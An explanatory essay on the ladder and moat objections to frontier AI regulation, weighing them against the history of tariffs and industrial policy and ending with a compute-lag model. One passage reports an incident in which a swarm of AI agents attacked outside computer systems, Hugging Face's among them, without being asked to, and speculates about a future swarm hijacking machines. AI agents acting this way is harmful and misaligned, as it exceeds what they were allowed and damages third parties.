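# "Kicking away the ladder" and "regulatory moat" objections to AI safety regulation

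## The two objections and what each must prove

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking his industry to slow how quickly it makes AI models more capable. A Global Times editorial called it a "Cold War playbook" directed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The Global Times is a Chinese state-backed tabloid. In a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, the American investor Michael Burry, best known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, called the appeals for a slowdown "self-serving" because competition was "coming up fast" and going slow benefits whoever is already ahead.

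The two similar-sounding complaints concern different victims. The Chinese editorial writers had in mind a country trying to catch up, while Burry had in mind rival companies in any country. A rule can hurt one group without hurting the other. For example, a ban on selling advanced chips to China does not hurt a start-up in California, and a laboratory in Hangzhou is unaffected by a licensing law that binds only American developers.

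Both objections are older than AI. In 1841 the German economist Friedrich List accused Britain of "kicking away the ladder", meaning that it had grown rich by certain means and then denied them to poorer countries. The ladder argument about AI is the same charge, that leaders forbid latecomers the means they themselves used to rise. A "moat", in investors' slang, is whatever keeps competitors away from a company's business. The moat argument is that safety rules protect incumbents (companies already established at or near the front of a market) by burdening their challengers more.

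### The rules in dispute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, answer a chemistry question and plan a holiday without being built specifically for any of these tasks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, defined the class by danger instead of rank, as highly capable general models that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Its examples included helping a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control. The word "could" makes this definition hard to write into law, because some of the rules have to apply before anybody knows what a model can do. The law therefore needs a proxy for danger.

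The usual stand-in is a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of calculations (counted in FLOP, floating-point operations) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as about six times the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer can calculate this before training starts, but it measures the effort put into a model rather than its performance. Anderljung and colleagues, who suggested compute as a first way to identify the models that matter, warned that good data and new algorithms can also produce leading performance, and they admitted that their definition was not precise enough for a law.

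A threshold also bears on both objections because it determines which developers the rule covers. A high threshold exempts most start-ups. But if the threshold stays fixed as the frontier advances, a rule written to cover this year's leaders may in a few years cover only the developers behind them.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that organisations can run and adapt themselves instead of relying on a closed system that the developer controls. But a developer who later discovers a danger in an open-weight model can't recall the copies. R1 also shows why people so easily confuse the two objections, since DeepSeek is challenging the established companies and comes from a country trying to catch up with the United States.

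Pre-release approval is the strictest rule in the dispute. It bars a developer from releasing a model, or from training it further, until an authority or a licensed tester has cleared it. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences of this kind in 2023. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which followed his first essay in November 2026, outlines American legislation that also includes an element of approval. State agencies or licensed third parties would test the most advanced models, and the authorities could block training or deployment in some conditions, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A law that requires a company to publish a risk report but lets it release any model is much milder, and an objection that defeats pre-release approval may not apply to it.

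Supporters of these rules mostly rely on the catastrophic-risk rationale, the claim that a rule would prevent mass harm, such as an AI-aided biological attack or the loss of human control over AI systems. Amodei's version starts from a real incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He grants that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally out of line with its makers' wishes, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

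Economists call such harm an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who did not agree to it. A company that holds a model back bears most of the cost of the delay, through lost sales and a weaker position against competitors. If the model does enormous damage, most of it falls on other people. Without regulation, companies will therefore tend to take more risk than the public would choose, even if everyone who works at them is decent. This is the reason for having a rule at all, and anyone making either objection has to address it.

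### The ladder argument

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The leading countries rose without the rule.
2. The rule holds latecomers back more than it holds back leaders.
3. The progress that latecomers lose matters.
4. No independent reason justifies the rule.

If all four are true, the leaders have no business imposing the rule on anybody else.

The "kicking away the ladder" objection requires that a rule restrict something the leaders have already done without that restriction. It is easy to show that they rose without most of the rules now under discussion, but that isn't enough. A law that applies only to models more capable than any in existence doesn't meet the requirement, because nobody has built such models yet and the leaders will be the first to do so.

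This premise can also serve as evidence. The leaders trained one model after another without anyone's permission and no catastrophe followed, so perhaps permission isn't needed. The strength of that inference depends on how much the next models resemble the old ones, and Amodei thinks they don't resemble them much. He writes that slowing AI down "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. If he is right, the record of the past few years is weak evidence about the next models, though it is much stronger evidence if he is wrong.

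Whether a rule holds latecomers back more depends on the rule, and Amodei proposes measures with opposite effects. A slowdown confined to American companies helps China catch up. Amodei accepts this, and Kumari reports his view that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. Amodei also wants to restrict sales of powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China, and he expects these restrictions to widen the American lead over the next three to five years. The ladder argument clearly applies to the chip controls, but its second premise looks false for the slowdown alone.

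The lost progress must also matter. A country that cannot train a leading model may still be able to download a slightly worse one, which may be enough for a hospital or a tax office. But a country that borrows its models depends on whoever makes them. Kumari describes the prospect of countries outside the two leading powers having to work within systems that others have largely designed. How much the loss matters will vary by country and by capability. Losing a cheap tutor for every schoolchild would be serious, but most people could accept losing a tool for breaking into power stations.

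The argument depends mostly on the claim that no independent reason justifies the rule. Rich countries drove on leaded petrol for decades. Suppose that a ban costs a poor country more than it costs a rich one, and that the money would otherwise have gone into something useful. The first three premises are then true of the ban, but the ban is still right, because lead poisons children whoever's car it comes from. The poor country still has a claim to help, since the rich countries used the cheap, dirty option while it was open to them and may well owe others the price of the clean one. That demand is serious, but it concerns the terms on which the rule applies, and a country can make it while accepting the rule.

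"Independent" here has to mean independent of the wish to stay ahead. A good test is whether the reason would still hold if the leader and the latecomer changed places. The danger that people lose control of an AI system would remain, since such a system would threaten Beijing and Washington alike, but the aim of keeping the United States in the lead would not. *'Nuclear energy' or 'nuclear weapons'?* (Global Times, 2026) objects to the second sort of reason when it complains that some in the West treat any competitor "seeking to catch up as a threat to be contained". Amodei offers both sorts. He fears loss of control, and he also fears what authoritarian governments would do with the most powerful AI. The second fear may be reasonable, but a latecomer has no reason to accept it as neutral, and a defender who relies on it concedes much of the ladder critic's case.

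### The moat argument

This one takes three premises:

1. Incumbents seek the rule.
2. The rule burdens their challengers more than it burdens them.
3. Its safety benefit is too small, or the public could get the same benefit at less cost to competition.

The argument doesn't need its most quoted premise, that incumbents seek the rule. A clumsy law that no company asked for can ruin start-ups as thoroughly as one that a lobbyist drafted, and if it does so without improving safety, it is a bad law. Incumbents' support for a rule adds a suspicion of regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the industry or company it governs. Even as a statement of fact, the premise needs care, because incumbents disagree. The Indian Express reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI sided with Amodei, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, also an incumbent, opposed an industry-wide slowdown.

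A critic who wants to show that a rule burdens challengers more has to say which challengers. A three-person start-up that builds an app on another company's model will never come near a high compute threshold. Companies just large enough to cross the threshold, but too small to absorb the cost easily, would have a real grievance. So would developers of open-weight models if the law requires something they cannot do, such as withdrawing a model after release.

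Critics can defend the last premise in two ways. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will say that the benefit is too small. Someone who takes the danger seriously can still say that a less restrictive rule would deal with it. Jack Dorsey, the former head of Twitter, comes close to this second position. He supports independent evaluation and tougher scrutiny of dangerous capabilities, but opposes restrictions that hand control of the frontier to the incumbent laboratories. As quoted in The Indian Express, he wrote, "Protecting a company's commercial advantage is not a 'safety goal.'" The second argument is harder to make, because the critic must name the less restrictive rule and give some reason to believe that it would work.

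### Motive, effect and justification

People who argue about AI regulation conflate three questions: why someone proposes a rule (motive), whom it favours (effect), and whether it is warranted (justification).

Suppose food vans begin parking on a busy street, and a restaurant owner there asks the council to require an automatic extinguisher above the fryers in every commercial kitchen, including the vans. She fitted hers years ago. A leaked email shows that she wants the vans gone, and an accountant works out that the device would cost a van a month's takings and the restaurant nothing. The email establishes her motive and the accountant's figures establish the rule's effect, but the council still doesn't know how often fryers catch fire and must ask the fire brigade. If two vans burned beside a crowded pavement last summer, the rule is probably a good one despite her motive. If the vans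 sell only ice cream, the rule is pointless, whoever proposed it.

The effect still matters despite the fires. The council may conclude that vans need fire protection, but that a cheaper device is enough for such a small kitchen or that it should lend the owners the money.

Burry's case against the slowdown mixes all three questions. Dnews' *Οικονομικά συμφέροντα πίσω από τις εκκλήσεις για φρένο στην AI;* sets out his four reasons. One concerns justification. He says chatbots will not turn into AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can match people across the board), so there is nothing to slow down. Another, that a slowdown favours the companies already in the lead, concerns effect. The other two concern motive. He says companies about to sell shares to the public need hype, and that a slowdown they can't avoid looks better if they present it as a choice. If Burry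 is right about AGI and no lesser system is dangerous either, the rule is unwarranted and his other reasons hardly matter. If he is wrong about the danger, those reasons don't make it any smaller.

In the Chinese criticism, too, the American companies' motive is a separate question from whether the danger is real. Writers at the state-run China Daily said that the companies aimed "to blunt China's AI advance". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* notes that China's own standards body wants AI development monitored because the technology may go beyond human control. The companies could have the motive that China Daily's writers suspect and also be right about the danger.

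A critic can attack Amodei's plan without any theory of why he proposed it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports outside audits of risk reports but doubts that the testing requirements will have any real force. That objection would be just as strong if the plan came from someone with nothing to gain from it.

Motive still matters as evidence, because someone who stands to gain from a rule should not be the only source of evidence for it. The council should not rely on the restaurant owner's own count of van fires. The problem is worse with AI because the companies that ask for rules also hold much of the information about what their models can do. For the attack by OpenAI's agents, Amodei could cite an investigation by METR, an organisation outside both companies that evaluates AI models, but the six to twelve months are his own estimate.

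## The ladder argument in economic history

Friedrich List's 1841 charge against Britain concerned tariffs. In *The Insular Supremacy and the Continental Powers*, a chapter of *The National System of Political Economy*, he wrote that Britain had built up its industry by importing raw materials, exporting finished goods and keeping out foreign manufactures. Once British factories had little to fear from competitors, he argued, British statesmen began recommending free trade to everyone else. List called this way of kicking away the ladder "a very common clever device".

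He illustrated the point with a conversation from the 1820s. The British minister George Canning went to Paris to persuade the French minister Joseph de Villèle to open France to more foreign competition. Villèle supposedly replied that this suited England because its industry was far advanced, and that France would do the same once its own factories had developed.

List accepted free trade as a final goal. He wanted moderate duties on manufactures, none on farm goods, and no protection in countries unsuited to industry. He also thought that a country with industrial supremacy should open its own market, because competition would keep its manufacturers from growing lazy. In his view, Britain would have been right to drop its tariffs, but it had not yet done so, and he complained that it still charged duties of 50 to 70 per cent on foreign silk. He objected to Britain pressing free trade on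 countries that were not ready for it.

In *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), Ha-Joon Chang, a development economist at Cambridge, turned List's charge against the rich countries of his own day. These countries urged poor ones to adopt free trade, strong patents and independent central banks, but Chang argued that they had done without most of these things while they were getting rich themselves. His case combines a historical claim that today's rich countries used tariffs and subsidies as they developed, a causal claim that these tools helped them get rich, and a moral claim that it is unfair to deny the tools to poor countries now. The moral claim depends largely on whether the tools worked.

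### What the rich countries did

Chang's main figures come from the economic historian Paul Bairoch, who estimated average tariffs on manufactured goods. They appear in Foreign Policy in Focus' *Kicking Away the Ladder*, a report that Chang wrote in 2003. A selection:

| Country | 1820 | 1875 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 45–55% | 0% | 0% |
| United States | 35–45% | 40–50% | 44% |
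| France | many restrictions | 12–15% | 20% |
| Sweden | many restrictions | 3–5% | 20% |
| Germany (Prussia in 1820) | 8–12% | 4–6% | 13% |
| Switzerland | 8–12% | 4–6% | 9% |
| Belgium | 6–8% | 9–10% | 9% |
| Netherlands | 6–8% | 3–5% | 4% |

The figures for 1820 and 1875 are very approximate. "Many restrictions" means that a country limited imports in so many other ways that an average tariff would mean little.

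Britain protected its manufacturers from at least 1721, when Robert Walpole's government raised duties on foreign manufactures, cut them on raw materials and extended subsidies for exports. A century later, about two generations into the Industrial Revolution, Britain still charged a tariff of about 50 per cent on foreign manufactures. In 1846 Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which protected British grain, but most other tariffs lasted until after 1860.

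The United States started with low tariffs and raised them. Its first tariff act, in 1789, set a flat rate of 5 per cent with some exceptions, and the average stayed around 12.5 per cent until the war with Britain in 1812. Congress then doubled all tariffs to pay for the war, and an 1816 law kept them near that level. American tariffs on manufactures remained among the highest in the world until 1945, but had fallen to 14 per cent by 1950. Chang quotes President Ulysses Grant's prediction that his country would adopt free trade within 200 years, "when America has gotten out of protection all that it can offer".

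Chang also cites figures from the economist John Nye to argue that Britain was more protectionist than France, contrary to both countries' reputations. In 1821–25 British customs revenue was 53.1 per cent of the value of net imports, against 20.3 per cent in France, and the British ratio stayed higher until the late 1870s. But the ratio counts duties on all imports, including goods that no British factory made. In 1871–75, when Britain had no tariff on manufactures, its ratio was still 6.7 per cent. The ratio is therefore good evidence that Britain did not have free trade in the 1820s, but weaker evidence that it protected its manufacturers more than France did.

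Today's rich countries were also late to adopt many institutions. Switzerland had no patent law until 1907, and Chang thinks this helped Swiss firms copy German ideas in chemicals and pharmaceuticals. The Netherlands abolished its patent law in 1869, on the grounds that patents were monopolies, and did not reintroduce one until 1912. The American federal government began recruiting staff by competitive examination only after 1883, and it had no modern central bank until 1913. Chang estimates that Britain in 1820 was somewhat richer than India at the start of this century, yet it had neither an income tax nor even universal male suffrage.

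The historical claim is well supported for Britain and the United States, the countries most often held up as models of free trade. It needs more care when Chang extends it to almost all rich countries. He can defend the broad claim that governments widely promoted industry in some way. Prussia, for instance, built roads, brought in skilled workers from abroad and gave monopoly rights to favoured producers. But Germany, Switzerland, Belgium and the Netherlands don't fit the narrower claim that rich countries used high tariffs. Chang says the Swiss and the Dutch were already close to the technological frontier and had little need of protection. That may well be true, but it also means that some countries became rich without high tariffs, the best-known policy in the ladder argument.

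### How infant-industry protection works

The causal claim is based on the theory of infant-industry protection, in which a government shelters a new domestic industry until it can compete with foreign producers. List learned the idea during his exile in the United States, where Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, had set it out in 1791.

Suppose a country's new cotton mills can make a bale of yarn for 130 crowns, while foreign mills sell one for 100. The foreign mills' only advantage is twenty years' more practice. Under free trade nobody buys the domestic yarn, so the mills close before their workers have learned the job. If the government puts a 30 per cent tariff on foreign yarn, its price rises to 130 and the domestic mills can stay open. Their mechanics learn to keep the machines running, and their managers learn to lay out a factory. After ten years they can make a bale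 for 95, so they survive when the government removes the tariff.

For those ten years, everyone who bought yarn paid up to 30 crowns a bale too much. List accepted this, writing in a passage reproduced in Online Library of Liberty's *Friedrich List and Manufacturing Power* that the nation "must sacrifice and give up a measure of material property" to gain skill and productive power. The policy is worthwhile only if the later gains are larger than the sacrifice, so the mills' survival alone doesn't justify it.

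The argument for protecting a new industry depends on either lenders refusing good projects or, more usually, knowledge leaking to rivals. Investors often fund businesses that lose money for years before making it back, so a mill owner who could keep all the benefit of ten years' practice could borrow against it and wouldn't need a tariff. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2015) gives an example of knowledge leaking in France around the time of the Revolution. An entrepreneur in Toulouse recruited twelve engineers from Britain to build a water-powered spinning mill. When it was finished, a firm in Aix hired three of them and a firm in the Gironde hired another, so rivals used skills that the Toulouse mill had paid to bring in. Where this happens, each firm would rather let another go first, and the industry may never start.

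Even then, a tariff is usually the wrong tool. Juhász notes that a subsidy to producers would support the mills without raising the price of yarn for buyers. But a subsidy requires tax revenue, and nineteenth-century governments had little to spare. Most had no income tax, which is one reason Chang thinks tariffs mattered more then than they do today.

The scheme can fail at any stage. The mills' costs may never fall, or the government may pick an industry in which the country will always be at a disadvantage. Owners who have had a tariff for ten years will also ask for ten more. *Debunking Protectionist Myths*, published by the Cato Institute, an American free-market think tank, denies that there is a logical case for infant-industry protection. That seems too strong, because the argument is sound if practice lowers costs and the knowledge spreads to other firms. The serious doubt is whether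 governments can identify such industries and later withdraw their support.

### Growth under tariffs and growth because of tariffs

The United States grew fast behind high tariffs, but the economist Douglas Irwin disputes that this is much evidence of the tariffs' effects. In a review of *Kicking Away the Ladder*, Irwin (2004) complained that Chang infers cause from correlation and never asks what would have happened without protection.

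Irwin's alternative explanation starts from the advantages that the United States already had. It was wealthy and literate, land ownership was widespread, and its government was stable and mostly respected private property. Goods and workers moved freely across a huge internal market. With all this in its favour, he thinks, the country would have advanced even under very inefficient trade policies. (The internal market is awkward for protectionists in another way, because it means that the most protected country in the world was also one of the largest free-trade areas.)

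He also cites Stephen Broadberry's research on productivity by sector. In the late nineteenth century the United States overtook Britain in income per head, largely because output per worker rose in services. Manufacturing, which the tariffs protected, was not the main source of the catch-up. This is the most damaging evidence in the review, but it isn't conclusive, because a protected factory could have raised productivity elsewhere, for example by making cheaper equipment for a railway. Anyone who believes that would have to show it, and Irwin complains that Chang doesn't try.

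Tariffs can slow industrialisation when they protect agriculture rather than industry. Irwin points out that the Corn Laws kept workers and capital on British farms while the cotton industry was growing. German tariffs on farm goods may have had the same effect in Germany later in the nineteenth century. List himself opposed protecting agriculture.

Some of Chang's own cases support the criticism. France and Sweden both raised industrial tariffs around 1892. Sweden then grew very fast, which Chang attributes to the switch to protection. France benefited little, which he attributes to the lack of a coherent French strategy for upgrading industry. He may be right about France, but if success is credited to tariffs and failure is blamed on a missing strategy, no outcome could count as evidence against tariffs.

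The Dutch case has a similar problem. Chang observes that the Netherlands, which had minimal tariffs and went decades without a patent law, was the second-richest country in the world in 1820 and had fallen behind six others by 1913. But two of the six, Switzerland and Belgium, had average tariffs on manufactures of only 9 per cent in 1913. Three of the others, Australia, New Zealand and Canada, differed from the Netherlands in many ways besides tariffs.

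Irwin's other main complaint is selection bias. Chang found that countries that became rich had used tariffs and subsidies, but he didn't check whether countries that stayed poor had used them just as much or more. Chang's work does offer a partial answer. He notes that colonial rule and unequal treaties forced free trade on most of the non-Western world in the late nineteenth century, so many of the countries that stayed poor had almost no tariffs. But colonies also lacked governments of their own, so it is hard to attribute their poverty to tariff policy.

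Chang and Irwin use the same loose reasoning about recent decades. Chang points out that income per head in developing countries grew by 3 per cent a year in 1960–80 and by only half that in the next two decades, when rich countries were pressing free-market reforms on them. Irwin replies that China and India did better after opening up to trade. Neither comparison separates trade policy from everything else that changed in those years, such as the debt crises of the 1980s.

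Irwin's criticism of Chang's proof succeeds, but it doesn't show that tariffs did no good. His confident claim that America would have flourished without them also rests on a counterfactual. Settling the question requires comparing places or industries that had protection with similar ones that did not.

### French cotton and Korean steel

An ordinary tariff makes such a comparison difficult, because it covers the whole country and the government may have chosen the industry for its good prospects. Réka Juhász avoided both problems by studying the Napoleonic Wars of 1803–15.

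Before the wars, Britain was far ahead of France in spinning cotton by machine, with about 18,000 spinning jennies (early multi-spindle machines) in 1790 to France's roughly 900. British law made catching up harder by banning the export of spinning machinery and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843. These bans were a more literal case of kicking away the ladder than advocating free trade was. French spinners blamed British competition for keeping them out of the business.

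In 1806 Napoleon declared a blockade to keep British goods out of the Continent. Smugglers got round it more easily in some places than in others. Southern France remained about as easy to reach as before, because the British navy controlled the Mediterranean and the Spanish revolt of 1808 opened a land route over the Pyrenees. Northern France had received its British yarn across the Channel, but now the yarn came by long detours through Germany or southern Europe. Juhász calculated the cheapest route from London to each French department, or district, and converted it into the equivalent distance overland, which rose on average from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. For French spinners the blockade worked like a tariff that was high in the north and low in the south, though Napoleon had imposed it to weaken Britain, not to help them.

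Juhász then used official reports to compare the number of mechanical spindles in each department in 1803 and 1812. Capacity grew more where British goods had become harder to get. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of departments by protection gained predicts extra capacity about equal to the average department's total at the end of the blockade.

The advantage lasted. In the 2015 version of Juhász's paper, each extra spindle that a region had in 1812 because of the blockade led to about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. The early machines were cheap and wore out in about ten years, so old equipment can't explain the difference. Firms in regions with more spinning were also more productive thirty years later, as the theory of shared learning predicts. The published version (Juhász 2018) reports that the better-protected regions produced more industrial value per head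 up to the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

This is good evidence that temporary protection can create a lasting industry. It is less clear that protection made France better off. France and Britain kept tariffs on each other's cotton goods after the wars, so the northern mills never had to compete at home with British yarn at free-trade prices. French cotton exports rose substantially, which suggests that some firms had become competitive. But Juhász compares regions of France, and spinning shrank in parts of the south, so some of the north's gain may have come at the south's expense. She writes that her results do not imply a case for protecting infant industries in similar settings.

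In *Manufacturing Revolutions*, Nathan Lane (2025) examined South Korea's drive to build up heavy and chemical industry between 1973 and 1979. Here President Park Chung-hee's government did choose the industries, picking steel, non-ferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals, mainly for military reasons. Richard Nixon had announced in 1969 that America's Asian allies would have to defend themselves, North Korea was arming, and the South had no arms industry. The main tool was cheap credit, with trade policy in a smaller role. Half of all domestic lending was in subsidised "policy loans", with interest rates averaging 5 percentage points below the benchmark.

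Lane compared the targeted industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing from 1967 to 1986, before, during and after the drive. The earlier years show how the two groups were developing without the policy, and the gap that opened after 1973 gives an estimate of its effect. He also compared the Korean industries with the same industries abroad, in case steel or shipbuilding was booming everywhere.

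Relative to other manufacturing, the targeted industries expanded output by more than 100 per cent and raised output per worker by more than 15 per cent. They also became 10 percentage points more likely to reach a comparative advantage, which means roughly that the country exports more of a product than its overall share of world trade would predict. Industries that bought steel, chemicals and machinery from the favoured sectors grew too. Many of the benefits continued after the government ended the drive, and an evaluation in 1979 would have missed some that appeared only afterwards.

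The planners, who had studied Japan's earlier success closely, may have chosen industries that would have grown anyway. Lane's comparisons make this less likely but don't rule it out. Steel's prospects also weren't obvious to the World Bank, which in 1969 helped block an early plan for a steel mill because Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel".

The Korean results can't show that Hamilton's tariffs worked, because Korea's policy consisted mostly of subsidised loans. They also don't give a full account of costs and benefits. Lane found no sign that the drive displaced investment in other industries, but someone had to pay for the subsidies, and Park pushed the programme through after seizing dictatorial powers in late 1972.

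Most economists used to be sceptical of such policies, but the field has become friendlier to them. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, judge that the older research was largely correlational and that the newer, more careful studies are generally more positive. Two of the three reviewers wrote the studies just described, so their review is not independent of that work. They also stress that effects depend on context, which fits the evidence here. French spinning and Korean steel both took root, but Irwin would rightly ask about the industries that didn't. Many Latin American, Asian and African governments protected their manufacturers in the 1950s and 1960s, and he reports that the results disappointed a good number of them.

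The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the causal claim, that temporary support can build an industry that outlives the support. This evidence is much better than when Chang wrote. It remains unproven that tariffs made Britain and the United States rich, and Broadberry's figures are evidence against this for the United States. Whether a particular poor country would gain from copying them depends on the industry, the policy and the government.

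### Whether it is unfair to forbid the tools

Chang says that rich countries deny these tools to poor ones through loans and trade rules. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and donor governments attach policy conditions to their money, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) limits tariffs and subsidies. He wants lenders to rewrite their conditions and WTO rules to leave poor countries more room for tariffs, subsidies and weaker patent laws.

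Irwin answers that poor countries are freer than Chang suggests. Article XVIII of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on trade in goods, lets governments promote selected industries to aid development. He thinks many don't use it because their past experience was bad. This is a fair reply about tariffs, but it doesn't address loans. A government that urgently needs money may have to give up its treaty right to protect its steel industry to satisfy a lender. Such pressure seems to have limits, though. Several lenders turned down Korea's early heavy-industry plans, and Park went ahead a few years later.

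Even if Chang is right that the restrictions bind, the history doesn't show that they are unfair. It does make them look hypocritical, and in Prospect's *Free trade fallacy* Chang calls the rich countries "poachers turned gamekeepers". But hypocritical advice can still be good, and the rich countries' past use of a practice, such as putting lead in petrol, doesn't give others a right to it.

A tariff on yarn is different because the usual reason for forbidding it is that free trade would be better for the poor country itself. The French and Korean studies have made it harder to be confident that this is always true. When the evidence is this mixed, the country that will suffer most from its own mistakes has a strong claim to decide. Irwin would add that the people who suffer may have little say, because an unaccountable government can keep a bad policy going for decades. He is right, but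 a lender's veto doesn't make the government more accountable.

Another reason to limit tariffs is that they hurt exporters in other countries and can provoke retaliation. This justifies some common rules, but it is a weaker objection to a small, poor country sheltering one industry for ten years than to a large, rich one doing the same. The moral claim is therefore sound for temporary tariffs and subsidies whose costs fall mainly on the country that adopts them, and it weakens as more of the cost falls on people elsewhere.

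## Which limits on frontier AI would hold latecomer countries back

Britain protected its manufacturers for more than a century before it recommended free trade to other countries. The leading AI companies rose much faster, but their early years fit the first premise of the ladder argument, that the leaders rose without the rule. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3, the forerunner of the model behind the first ChatGPT, mostly on text that it and others had copied from the public web. It did not need government approval to start, and it did not ask the writers for permission. Other companies had the same freedom. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), at least 94 companies built more than 250 foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many uses) between 2018 and 2024.

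The companies faced no AI rules, but other laws still applied to them, and authors and newspapers have since sued several of them for copyright infringement. Still, the leaders have had years to sell what they built from the copied text and to learn from building it. If governments now banned such copying, newcomers would have to pay for the kind of material that the leaders took for free, and List's charge would fit well. The ban would also apply to the leaders' next models, but they would already have customers and money for licences.

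A limit on the size of training runs fits the premise only if it forbids a size that the leaders have already reached. Even then, it may not hold latecomers back more than leaders, because the leaders would be the first to reach a limit that is the same for everyone.

### Who raises the objection

On 14 September 2026, China's Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the United States. Guo said that countries should develop AI in an open and inclusive way, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt efforts to govern it globally, NDTV Profit reported. This was a mild complaint about rivalry, and Guo didn't accuse the United States of forbidding what it had once done itself.

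Analysts interviewed by the Global Times go further. In Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, accuses the front-runners of trying to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told the newspaper that no company would really slow down, because each wants the others to slow while it keeps going. This is List's charge, though without his image of the ladder. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) does use the image, but its "development ladder" is the climb from farming through factory work to advanced exports, and the threat to it is automation, not regulation.

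China also speaks on behalf of poorer countries. Participants in an Atlantic Council workshop said that Beijing presents Western-style AI governance as an obstacle to development in the Global South (loosely, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) because it raises costs and creates barriers to entry. *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* (Christoph, 2026) reports that 29 countries, most of them from the Global South, signed the founding accord of a Chinese-convened World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026. Signing suggests that these countries want a part in making the rules, and they may also want those rules to be strict.

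Some writers who side with developing countries do want strict limits. *AI regulation talk*, an essay in the online outlet Bot Populi, says that dominant countries and technology companies profited from a "finders keepers" digital economy, which comes close to the ladder argument's first premise. It also says that poorer countries cannot catch up. Yet the essay criticises governments for weakening AI rules in 2025 and calls for a precautionary approach to new AI, with clear accountability for companies. It argues that the powerful should carry a heavier share of the burden, and calls this "common but differentiated responsibilities", a phrase from climate diplomacy.

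Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that Western states and companies dominate the making of AI rules and often sideline the concerns of the countries where most people live. United Nations University's *Algorithm Divide* states the second premise in terms of trade. A firm in a poor country may have a safe product but lack the lawyers and engineers to prove it, so a well-meant safety rule can keep the firm out of rich markets much as a tariff would. International help with compliance could prevent this.

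The Chinese analysts and Bot Populi's writers both object to rules that the leaders write. The analysts want the slowdown dropped, while Bot Populi's writers would accept even tougher limits on the companies if poorer countries had a fair say and a smaller share of the burden.

### How four kinds of limit change the gap

Suppose that a leader trains its best model with five times as much compute as a follower, and that both increase their compute fivefold each year. The follower will reach the leader's present level in a year, so it is one year behind. For other numbers, the lag is

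lag in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(follower's yearly growth factor)

In the table, the follower's present compute is 1 and the leader's is 5, a ratio of 5. The growth factor is also 5, so the lag is ln 5 ÷ ln 5 = 1.

| Limit | Leader in a year | Follower in a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 5 | Follower stays 1 year behind |
| Cap for everyone at the leader's present level | 5 | 5 | Follower draws level in 1 year |
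| Both slow to twofold growth | 10 | 2 | Lag grows to about 2.3 years |
| Only the leader slows to twofold growth | 10 | 5 | Follower draws level in about 1.8 years |
| Newcomers must stop at 3, leader exempt | 25 | 3 | Follower never catches up |

The cap stops the leader at once but lets the follower grow for another year, which is the opposite of kicking away the ladder. A follower that expected to overtake the leader would still lose something, because the cap also stops the follower once it catches up.

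A shared slowdown is harder to judge. The leader still has five times as much compute as the follower, so defenders can truthfully say that neither side has lost ground. But critics can point out that the lag has more than doubled, since the follower now needs ln 5 ÷ ln 2, or about 2.3 years, to reach the leader's present level. The right measure depends on why the country wants AI. A hospital waiting for a model that can read scans cares about when it arrives, while a general comparing his systems with a rival's may care more about the ratio of compute.

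If the leader alone slows down, the follower gains on it by a factor of 2.5 each year and closes a fivefold gap in about 1.8 years (ln 5 ÷ ln 2.5). This is why Amodei thinks American companies can slow down on their own only as far as their lead allows.

The limit that exempts the leader is the one that truly kicks away the ladder. The follower reaches the limit in about eight months and has to stop, while the leader keeps adding compute. After two years the leader has more than 40 times as much. A law could have a milder version of this effect without naming anyone if it covered only models trained after a certain date. The leader could then keep selling its existing model, while nobody else could build one as large.

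Chip controls can reverse the effect of a one-sided slowdown. If the leader slows to twofold growth, as before, but a chip shortage cuts the follower's growth from fivefold to threefold, the follower takes about four years to catch up. If the shortage cuts the follower's growth to 1.5-fold, it never catches up, and after three years the leader has about 12 times as much compute, up from five times. Amodei wants both measures, so if he is right that the American lead will widen, his package as a whole would hold China back.

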